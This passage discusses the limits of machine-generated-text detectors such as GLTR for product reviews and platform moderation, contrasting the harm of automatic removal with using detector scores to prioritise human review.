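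Product reviews raise a similar problem. A customer who bought a kettle may ask a chat assistant to tidy up a review, while a seller may pay people to praise a kettle they have never seen. A detector would flag the honest review and pass the fraudulent ones. Purchase records and the timing of reviews are more direct evidence of fraud, and reviews are often too short for a reliable histogram.

### Filtering, ranking and removal

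The harm done by a mistake depends on where the detector is used. If a provider wrongly sends an email to the junk folder, the recipient can usually still find it and mark the sender as safe, though the mistake can be serious if the message was a job offer. When a platform wrongly removes a political post, nobody else can read it, and restoring it after an election does not repair the damage. The removal also implies that the writer is a bot or a foreign agent. With a rank-based detector, these mistakes would disproportionately affect people writing in a second language, who may include immigrants discussing the laws that affect them.

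A platform that received a million posts in a day, 1% of them machine-written, and deleted everything GLTR flagged would also make many mistakes. At GLTR's average rates on the RAID benchmark, it would remove 49,500 human posts, about eight for every machine post removed. Many of those machine posts would be harmless.

The same score could help the platform's staff decide which posts to examine first. If they can examine 1,000 posts a day, a random sample of all posts would include about 10 machine-written ones, compared with about 112 in a random sample of flagged posts. Staff can then look for evidence beyond the text, such as stolen photographs, shared links or identical posting times. A wrong flag takes a few minutes of their time and doesn't harm the writer.

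Ranking by detector score helps only if suspicious items are more common among the high scores. The fox8 study gives reason for caution, because only a few of its 250 highest-scoring accounts were suspicious. A platform would have to exclude very short posts and add some randomly chosen items to the review queue. If the random items are suspicious as often as the high-scoring ones, the score is useless for ranking. Posts written before ChatGPT would provide a separate check on the false positive rate, as older messages did for email.

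Once investigators have linked a group of accounts by other means, they could also compare the group's average score with that of similar accounts posting on the same subject in the same language. A clear difference would suggest that the group used a model, which may help explain how a few operators kept so many accounts active. Finding no difference would not clear the group, since its operators may have used human writers, copied text or a generator that the detector misses.

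A platform can also take measures milder than deleting a post. Yang and Menczer mention requiring an account to prove that content is organic before a large audience can see it. If a high score led only to this check, most people flagged by mistake could pass it and keep posting. But a day's delay can still silence someone reporting from a protest or a polling station, so even this check needs more evidence than a text score for urgent political posts.
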